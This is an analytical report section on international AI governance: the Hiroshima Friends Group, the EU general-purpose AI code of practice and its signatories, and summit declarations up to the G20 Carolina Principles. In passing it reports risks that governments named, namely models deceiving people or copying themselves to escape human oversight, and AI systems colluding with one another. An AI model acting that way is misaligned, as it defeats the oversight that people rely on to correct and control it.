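### Who belongs to the Friends Group

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 members, including the European Union. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the founders as mostly OECD members, so many of them already cooperated on AI policy.

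A government joins the Friends Group by supporting the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process. The code's eleven actions are addressed to organisations that develop AI, so a member government doesn't have to test models, publish anything or persuade any company to report. Even the Hague Code requires more, since its subscribers promise to make an annual declaration.

Nine countries joined over the next year and a half. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, shows that Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined during 2024. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025. The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) lists 57 countries and the European Union as members in October 2025.

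| Region | Countries | Members in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | All 27 EU states, Britain, Iceland, Norway, Serbia |
| East, South and South-East Asia | 11 | Brunei, Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Japan, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, Viet Nam |
| Latin America | 5 | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico |
| Africa | 3 | Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Middle East | 3 | Israel, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
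| North America | 2 | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | 2 | Australia, New Zealand |

More than half of the Friends Group's member countries are European. Africa had no founding members and only three members in 2025, compared with 42 African subscribers to the Hague Code. Japan has recruited best in South-East Asia, where eight governments belonged by October 2025, five of which had joined after the launch.

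The United States belongs to the Friends Group, although it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. It probably belongs partly because the group requires little and partly because, as a G7 member, the United States helped write the code. China was not a member as of October 2025.

Membership had reached 66 by March 2026. The list of governments that sent ministers to that month's meeting suggests that Peru and Switzerland had joined in the meantime, and the Philippines probably had too.

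### The Partners' Community and the two meetings

The members first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. They presented their national AI policies, heard from experts and international organisations, and visited a government research institute and the Japanese technology company NEC. According to the ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, Japan also launched the Partners' Community at the meeting, a parallel group for companies and international organisations. Partners are supposed to help member governments put the process into practice and to bring more companies into the reporting framework.

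The community's sixteen founding partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank. Ten more had joined by October, including Anthropic and CAIDP, and there were 38 by March 2026. Partners don't have to report, but Bogen and colleagues found that most of the developers and deployers among them had done so. The community may have encouraged some of them to report. But it's at least as likely that the companies that became partners were already willing to, since several of the founders had promised to report three weeks before the community existed.

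The second meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) records that 34 of the 66 members attended, nine of them at ministerial level, along with 32 of the 38 partners. Companies and international organisations thus attended at a higher rate than governments, as one would expect if supporting the "spirit" of the process required nothing of many governments. Distance and the cost of sending a delegation must also have kept some away.

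Participants spent about three hours of the second day in four discussion groups. The meeting ended with an action plan for the coming year, which members and partners carry out voluntarily.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided its plan between governing AI and using it. On governance, the OECD, Japan and Thailand run workshops on the reporting framework and the OECD's AI principles. Egypt and Singapore help lead seminars. Singapore and Japan are also comparing the Hiroshima code, clause by clause, with the guide to AI governance used in South-East Asia. On use, the World Bank and Japan offer Friends Group members courses through a new AI Academy, covering skills, infrastructure, small models and applications in local languages.

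The plan lists only four governments (Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand) as leading an activity. Companies and other partners supply most of the rest, and many of their entries describe things they were already doing. For example, Autodesk lists its free software for students, and Salesforce lists its online courses. Few items directly concern the most capable systems. One is a workshop by SaferAI, a European non-profit, on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. The plan is mostly about helping countries adopt AI, which is probably what many members wanted.

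### What members get and what they contribute

Training is the most tangible gain for a state without a leading developer. Besides the AI Academy, Japan's aid agency planned to expand an online AI programme it ran for developing countries in 2025. The United Nations Development Programme, another partner, intended to help more than twenty countries prepare AI strategies. A small ministry could learn a good deal from these programmes, but not all of them depend on the Friends Group. The UN programme would presumably help these governments even if Japan had not listed it in an action plan.

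Some governments may value ties with Japan more than the code itself. *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a week-long tour for officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. The tour began with the Friends Group meeting. Five of the thirteen items on the schedule were meetings with start-ups, and others were visits to a drone manufacturer, a telecommunications company and two research centres. The organisers hoped to promote understanding of Japan's AI industry and build networks, which helps Japanese exporters as well as the visitors.

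Brazil, which does not belong to the group, joined the tour and attended the meeting as an observer. Including it was probably sensible outreach, since a government that has seen the benefits may decide to join. But the tour was not strictly a club benefit, because a non-member received it too. The AI Academy's courses are a better example of a club benefit if Japan and the World Bank reserve them for members, as the plan implies.

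Some governments value the recognition that membership brings. When the United Arab Emirates joined as a founding member, its AI minister celebrated the "momentous stride" on social media and noted that it was the only Arab country in the group, according to The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024). Egypt has since joined, and this kind of prestige diminishes as a group grows.

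The company reports could also help governments buy AI systems. An official choosing a chatbot for a tax office can read how a supplier handles incidents and who is responsible for risk. A small state would struggle to get such answers from a large American company on its own. But the reports are public, so a government can use them without joining the Friends Group. Many are also too general to base a purchase on, though Thailand's and Singapore's workshops may help officials work out what else to ask.

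In return, these governments mainly add breadth. A code that 66 members support looks less like a project of seven rich countries, and developers that want to sell in all those places have more reason to follow one text than many. Members with their own rules can also show how the code fits with those rules, as Singapore is doing. These contributions don't bring any frontier developer under the code, because nearly all the members that have joined since 2024 come from countries without one.

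Members could contribute much more as customers. Bogen and colleagues propose that Friends Group governments, and large companies that use AI, treat a meaningful report as an advantage when they award contracts, funding or partnerships. If dozens of governments bought on that basis, Meta or xAI could have a commercial reason to report, which the Hiroshima brand alone does not seem to provide. The 2026 action plan contains no such measure. Governments may hesitate because a preference for companies that report would favour large foreign suppliers over local firms, some of which aren't eligible to report.

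### A text that most members did not write

The G7 agreed the code in October 2023 and Japan launched the Friends Group the following May, so every government outside the G7 and the European Union was joining to support a code that was already finished. Most of them had no part in the questionnaire either. The experts who helped draft it came from G7 countries, and the ten countries in the 2024 pilot were Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. A government in Africa or South-East Asia could fairly object that Japan was asking it to endorse the code without seeking its opinion.

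At the time of the launch, GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI* quoted a sceptic, David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. He called the process a rather incremental attempt at global regulation and said it showed that Japan "wants to influence how countries regulate AI". On this view, the Friends Group is a tool of Japanese diplomacy to which its members lend their names. Joining could still be worthwhile for them if it brings training and contacts and imposes no burden.

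The organisers answer that the text can change and that countries can apply it in their own way. The code describes itself as a "living document", open to revision after consultation. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its official Tomoaki Shimada said at the 2026 meeting that Japan intended to "co-create" AI ecosystems suited to each country's circumstances. Some members make a similar case. *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the group as a way to bring diverse voices from the Indo-Pacific into the discussion.

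This answer has some merit. A workshop that Thailand is co-hosting will collect South-East Asian views on an OECD toolkit for AI policy, and the comparison with the region's own guide could show where the Hiroshima code fits badly. But these projects adapt the code to local conditions after it has been written. The 2026 revision changed the questionnaire but not the eleven actions, and the Friends Group has no formal power to amend either. A government with a serious objection to Action 7 or Action 11 can raise it in Tokyo but cannot require the G7 to take it up.

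Widening eligibility would be an easier concession than reopening the code's text. Under the rules in January 2026, a developer in Indonesia or Nigeria could not report under the code, even though its government supported it. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD accept reports from organisations in every Friends Group country and consider a lighter form for those with little capacity.

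## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

A developer that signs the European Union's code of practice gets an easier way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Neither the Seoul nor the Hiroshima code can offer an easier way to show compliance with a law. The Act sets duties for every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025.

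The code is European, but developers anywhere can sign it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code invites any current or future provider of a general-purpose AI model, and most of the frontier developers that have signed are American. They have reason to care about European law because the AI Act also covers companies outside the EU that make a model available there, whether through a download, a cloud service or an app, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models. These companies can avoid the Act's duties only by keeping their models off the European market.

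Few companies in the EU train models near the frontier, and Mistral is the best known of them. The code is therefore also a test of whether governments can use the size of their market to persuade developers based elsewhere to join.

### What the AI Act requires

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The model's provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give companies that build products on the model information they can use. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

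Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

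Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. They may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Whatever it decides, the AI Office should at least learn that a large model is coming.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative, but not from the copyright duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. It could matter for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released models that anyone can download.

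These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### The three chapters

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting from July 2024. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, copyright holders and member states, and over 1,600 written submissions. Companies could therefore comment on the text before deciding whether to sign it, whereas most governments in the Hiroshima Friends Group had no chance to comment on the Hiroshima text.

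The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers. The transparency chapter is mainly a form in which a provider records what the Act requires it to document. The copyright chapter goes beyond documentation. According to *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, signatories commit to collecting only content they may lawfully use, respecting copyright holders' reservations of rights, trying to prevent outputs that infringe copyright, and setting up a complaints process.

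The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. They write and update a safety framework, as they would under the Seoul commitments, identify the risks, and work out scenarios in which each could lead to harm. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is considerably firmer than the Seoul text's "as appropriate", although the state of the art will change and companies may well disagree about what it is.

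*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the chapter's examples of safeguards. A company might remove harmful material from its training data, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It might also release a model in stages, beginning with vetted users, or withhold the weights at first. The chapter also covers newer dangers, such as AI systems colluding with one another, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers relevant to AI agents.

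### What a signatory gains

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures to the AI Office and explains why they are adequate |
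| What the AI Office checks | Mainly whether the company follows the code | Whether the measures meet the Act, for instance through a comparison with the code |
| Requests for information and access to models | As needed | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Incomplete measures before August 2026 | AI Office presumed good faith | No such promise |
| Fines | Commission takes commitments under the code into account | No commitments under the code to take into account |

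Signing the code gives a company only an accepted way to prove that it complies. UGGC Avocats and *Regulating AI Agents* overstate this benefit. Both state that signatories receive a presumption of conformity, which would mean that the Commission starts by assuming they comply. The Commission reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules that European standards bodies have yet to complete for these models.

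The Commission also regards the code as a stopgap until those standards exist. Once they do, a company could get a stronger legal benefit without signing the code, which would weaken the main reason to sign.

A provider can sign the code but leave out a chapter, losing only the benefits for that chapter. It can also withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so companies will have regular occasions to reconsider their participation.

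### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office could not issue fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Office's powers over general-purpose models as requesting documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrective steps and issuing fines. The corrective steps can include withdrawing a model from the market, which could cost a frontier developer far more than a fine.

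Under current law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of its turnover. The Commission must first show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the company can respond to the findings before any decision. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

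A company can also be fined for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or denying the AI Office access to a model. Neither the Seoul nor the Hiroshima code gives an outside body comparable powers.

The AI Office used the first of its powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the office's first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, security, external testing and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than thirty companies that had neither published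 a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Requests for information are an early step, and the Commission may find it hard to check the replies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the AI Office to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office's existing resources include a panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

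### Who has signed

The first list of signatories to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included about 26 companies, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). On 9 September 2026, the code had 21 full signatories, and xAI had signed a single chapter.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, and had signed the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
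| Signed all three chapters, but not the Seoul commitments | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and others |

The signatories, like the organisations that report under the Hiroshima code, are a mix of frontier AI developers and other companies, such as the Italian telecommunications company Fastweb. Most of the code's coverage comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so the departure of several small firms would barely change it.

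Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed at least part of the EU code. None of the Chinese, South Korean or Emirati companies among the twenty has done so. All the leading developers that signed the EU code had already signed at Seoul, where they had no added legal reason to sign.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also argued that this "over-reach" would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025).

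The Commission disputes the claim about scope, maintaining that the code only helps providers meet duties they already have. Both positions have some merit, because the Act requires a company to assess and reduce systemic risk but leaves much of the method open, while the code specifies documents and procedures. A company could reasonably think it had a cheaper way to meet the same duty. But the Act lets it use that method if it can justify it, so the code's extra measures bind only companies that choose to sign.

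Kaplan's argument about legal uncertainty is harder to assess. The Commission promises signatories more legal certainty than non-signatories, whereas Kaplan expected signing to bring less. An ambiguous measure in the code could give the AI Office something else to question a company about. However, a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own method of compliance is adequate, which seems at least as uncertain.

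Meta's refusal concerns this particular code rather than voluntary commitments in general. De Biase reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026) on 1 August 2026 that Meta had accepted the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which had more than 180 signatories by then. The legal duties behind that code took effect the next day. Meta also signed the White House accord in September.

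### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter. In the statement, which appears in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said it supported AI safety but called other requirements of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It described the copyright provisions as clear over-reach. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

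Splitting the code into chapters kept xAI, a key party, in the chapter that matters most for dangerous capabilities. If the Commission had required companies to sign the whole code or none of it, xAI might not have signed at all. The risk is that companies will sign only the least demanding chapter. This hasn't happened on a large scale, since xAI is the only signatory listed with a partial signature. The law also limits the damage, because it still imposes duties on xAI in the areas covered by the two chapters it refused. An international code without a law behind it would lack this protection if signatories dropped a chapter.

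### The absence of Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list, nor are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul. Unlike Meta, none of the five seems to have publicly explained its absence, so it is unclear whether they rejected the code, are still considering it or never gave it much thought.

A Chinese company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, which can include offering it for download, has the same duties as an American one. The AI Office can ask it for documents whether or not it has signed the code. The Commission may find it harder to collect a fine from a company with little revenue or property in Europe, so the threat of one probably matters less to some Chinese developers than to Google or Microsoft.

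### How far the threat of law explains the signatures

The timing suggests that the law had a strong influence. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, a day before the duties began. Google announced its decision on 30 July and xAI on 31 July, and the first list of signatories followed on 1 August. The code gained more signatories in three weeks than the Seoul commitments had gained in nine months. Some of the rush would have happened without the law, because any deadline tends to produce signatures near it.

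The companies' statements when they signed are better evidence. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google warned of unintended consequences of the AI Act when it announced that it would sign. Kent Walker, the Google executive who made the commitment, said the rules risked slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI. xAI was even more critical of the parts of the code it did not sign. Companies this critical of the rules would probably not have signed a similar text if the duties behind it had been optional.

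Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters before his company had finished reading the documents that it would probably sign, and that he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such contact is also a club benefit. Signatories have since formed a task force, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. A company that expects to deal with a regulator for years may value a seat on the task force more than a small reduction in paperwork.

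Companies that stay out of the code face the same fines as those that sign, so the threat of fines can't explain the signatures by itself. But the law does remove most of the advantage of free-riding, because a company outside this code, unlike the outsider in the five-developer example, bears most of the cost of precautions anyway. A fairly small benefit, such as simpler proof of compliance, can then be enough to make signing worthwhile, though it was not enough for Meta.

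The list of signatories also had four fewer companies in September 2026 than in August 2025, even counting xAI, although the Commission had just gained the power to fine. If that power were driving decisions to sign, one would expect the number to rise. The Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear on the list, but that wouldn't explain why earlier ones had gone. One possible reason for the weak interest in signing is that the Commission had promised to be patient with signatories only for the first year, which had ended.

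There is little evidence that companies have been worse off since August 2026 for not signing the code. The AI Office questioned at least thirty companies about copyright because they had published no summary and joined no talks, and published accounts don't mention whether they had signed. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Nothing public yet shows that Meta has received more requests than its rivals or been penalised for refusing to sign.

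Signing the code has not spared companies from the Commission's questions. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk's summary of a report in Rapporteur, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. Signatories may still be regulated more lightly in routine matters, but outsiders can't see routine correspondence. The most serious incidents will attract the regulator's attention whether or not a company has signed.

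The law probably explains why companies signed so quickly and why some signed despite openly disliking the rules. It did not widen participation among leading developers beyond what Seoul had achieved, and Meta, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign the code. The law contributed more by making the commitments firmer. Nobody could make Mistral publish the safety framework it had promised at Seoul, but if one of its models poses systemic risk, the AI Office can now demand evidence of how the company manages that risk.

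There is less evidence that the code has changed developers' conduct. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). The timing is consistent with enforcement having encouraged disclosure. But OpenAI had published a safety framework long before the code existed, and its explanation of how existing work matched the code doesn't show that it tested its models differently.

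The incentive also depends on companies believing that the law will last. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness called the EU's regulatory barriers in technology "onerous", and a package of amendments later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on schedule. If the EU had postponed that too, companies that prepared early would have had reason to regret doing so, and it would have been harder to persuade companies to sign the next code.

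### Whether a code backed by fines is voluntary

Critics can object that companies have little real choice about signing. The Commission wrote the rules on how to prove compliance, offers an easier route to companies that sign its code, and warns the rest to expect more questions. A small company without a legal department may find it too expensive to prove compliance another way. On this view, the signatures reflect the regulator's power and are little evidence that companies agree with the code.

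The code is still voluntary because the fines punish breaches of the AI Act, which binds providers whether or not they sign, and no company can be fined merely for declining to sign. Meta publicly refused and can still comply with the Act by other means. xAI signed only one of the three chapters, and any signatory may leave. A code that offered no advantage would be more purely voluntary, but companies would have less reason to join it. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* places this arrangement in a longer European history, in which many people dismissed self-regulation as a poor substitute for law until the EU began giving industry codes legal backing.

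The reply is right about signing but less convincing about the code's contents. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the code and explain how the differences still satisfy the Act. Even companies that rejected the code are therefore assessed against it, which gives Kaplan's complaint about its scope some force. Meta can refuse to adopt a measure that goes further than the law requires, but it may still have to explain to the AI Office why the law doesn't require that measure.

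## Declarations by governments, from Bletchley to the G20 Carolina Principles

Governments have also made promises about AI to one another, in declarations at summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In September 2026, ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles. Only states and intergovernmental bodies have joined these declarations, so the declarations add little coverage of AI developers on their own. But they show which dangers governments will acknowledge together, and some have led to joint work that continued after the summit.

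| Declaration | Governments behind it | Notable absences | Most serious passage on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | The most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | Countries should address a broad range of AI risks |
| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil | Models could help make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight |
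| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | No leading AI power | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 ministers who met in Chapel Hill | South Africa, very probably | Supervised trials should keep "appropriate risk management" |

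### Bletchley

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announces an agreement among "28 countries", "including the US, EU and China". The list at the end names 28 countries plus the EU, although this wording suggests that the EU was one of the 28. In the same press release, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, refers more loosely to "more than 25 countries".

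The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. None of the later declarations described the possible harm in stronger terms.

The declaration committed governments to very little. They would support a research network on frontier safety and meet again, first at a small virtual summit co-hosted by South Korea within six months and then in France. The text gave developers a "particular responsibility" for safety, including testing, but a government could accept all of this without passing a law or inspecting a laboratory. That made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same document. It also helped that Sunak wanted China at Bletchley and invited it despite objections from members of his own party.

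Four G20 countries (Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa) are not on the list, and the only African countries on it are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. South Korea and France both held the follow-up meetings they had promised, and governments from the summit nominated experts for an international scientific report on AI safety, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

### Two texts from Seoul

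Sources give different numbers of signatories for Seoul because governments issued two texts there on successive days. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which accounts for the figure of eleven. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement. Its signatories were the same as Bletchley's, with the addition of Mexico and New Zealand and without Brazil, China and Ireland. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

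The leaders' declaration is fairly mild and mostly calls for cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity, but the ministers were much more specific. They described severe risks from models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also intended to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, for discussion before the French summit.

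This declaration came closer than any other to setting governments a task that outsiders could check, but the statement from the French summit contained no thresholds. The companies that signed the separate Seoul commitments did somewhat better than the governments, since most published safety frameworks.

The eleven leaders' declaration had a more lasting result. In an annex, they agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and a network of government safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Most of its first members came from the eleven, though Kenya was also a member.

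### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

According to the official French list, 58 countries, including China and India, signed the February 2025 statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Reports of "around sixty countries" include the two organisations, and some outlets gave 61.

The statement called for AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy, as part of a longer list of qualities that included openness and inclusiveness. It noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits and promised more work on threats to reliable information. It did not mention weapons or the loss of human control. Much of the text was about jobs, data centres' energy use and access to AI.

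Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest public explanation of the American refusal. Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Vance warned the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation. Vance also said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and advised other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. An administration with these views had little reason to join China in signing a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

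Britain had a different complaint. A government spokesperson said the statement did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address the harder questions AI raises for national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its stated concern about national security. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new American administration. Its national security objection cannot have been absolute, because in September 2026 it endorsed the G20 principles, which cover AI and national security even less.

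France would have struggled to satisfy both Britain and the United States. More detail on security and governance might have won over Britain, but it would have given the United States more to object to. Removing whatever sounded like regulation would have made the text vaguer, and Britain had already complained that it was too vague.

The statement lost standing because the United States, home to most leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which started the series of summits, rejected it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. The statement also set no deadline for a specific safety task, so there was little to follow up. When G20 ministers wrote about AI in September 2026, they acknowledged the G20's own AI principles but none of the four summits. France tried again that November with the Paris Call.

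### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The Indian government announced that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, so the number of countries was slightly lower. Higher totals probably include governments that joined after the summit closed. The United States and Britain, the two governments that had refused in Paris, both endorsed it, as did China.

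The declaration treats secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a condition for public trust and stresses voluntary measures by industry. It is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the initiatives it supports, such as a charter on wider access and shared collections of AI tools, are voluntary. It does not describe a catastrophe or name any capability that should worry governments. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the United States rejected global governance of AI. Because the declaration gave no international body any authority, his government could still endorse it.

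Companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Leading American developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, which governments could use to study its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, which has some value for safety because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi commitments do not include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, so a developer could keep them without delaying a release.

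India attracted developing countries partly by presenting the meeting as the first summit of the series in the Global South and concentrating on skills, uses of AI in public services and cheaper access to computing power. States without a leading developer usually care more about these subjects than about thresholds for frontier models. India also gave some developing countries a part in the preparations. Egypt and Kenya, for example, helped lead the working group on access to AI resources. By contrast, most members of the Hiroshima Friends Group joined after the G7 had finished its code.

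It's hard to tell how much the outreach mattered, because the declaration would have been easy to endorse anyway.

### How the Carolina Principles attracted rivals

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. According to the G20 Research Group, the G20's AI Task Force had ended the previous year, under South Africa's presidency, with a chair's statement, which a host can issue when members don't all agree on a text. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) reports that this time the ministers reached consensus on a six-part statement and on the Carolina Principles.

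The United States had begun with a stronger demand. Stan, citing Reuters, reported on the opening day that the White House wanted members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan thought this position was effective because it opposed the bodies that could write rules, which avoided an argument over which rules were best. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

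The final text does not contain that demand. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists 24 aims for new technologies in general and never mentions AI. The governments aim to fund basic research, simplify grant applications, let companies test products under supervision with some rules suspended, and use public purchasing to create early markets. On regulation, they aim to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and to limit new rules to matters that existing law can't adequately address. They also intend to consider what is lost when people adopt a useful technology late or not at all.

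Press reports made the principles sound stricter than they are. Business Standard reported that they call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation* quotes no text, but relays Kratsios's account, given on the first day without a copy, that signatories had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. The published text does not forbid new regulators or new laws. Under it, governments should focus new regulation on "novel considerations", and each government decides what is novel.

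This latitude is probably the main reason such different governments could agree. The European Union can argue that its AI Act deals with problems older laws didn't cover. China can point to the call for members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, which also suits an American administration that opposes international oversight. The principles apply "in a flexible manner", and many describe things that large economies already do, such as funding research, so a government could endorse the list without changing its domestic policy.

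The timing may have helped too. President Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington a few weeks later, and endorsing the principles let China show goodwill without conceding much. The two governments still disagreed about AI. Business Standard reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had called leading American models "distorted" that same week, and that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, saw no reason to ease restrictions on advanced chip exports to China.

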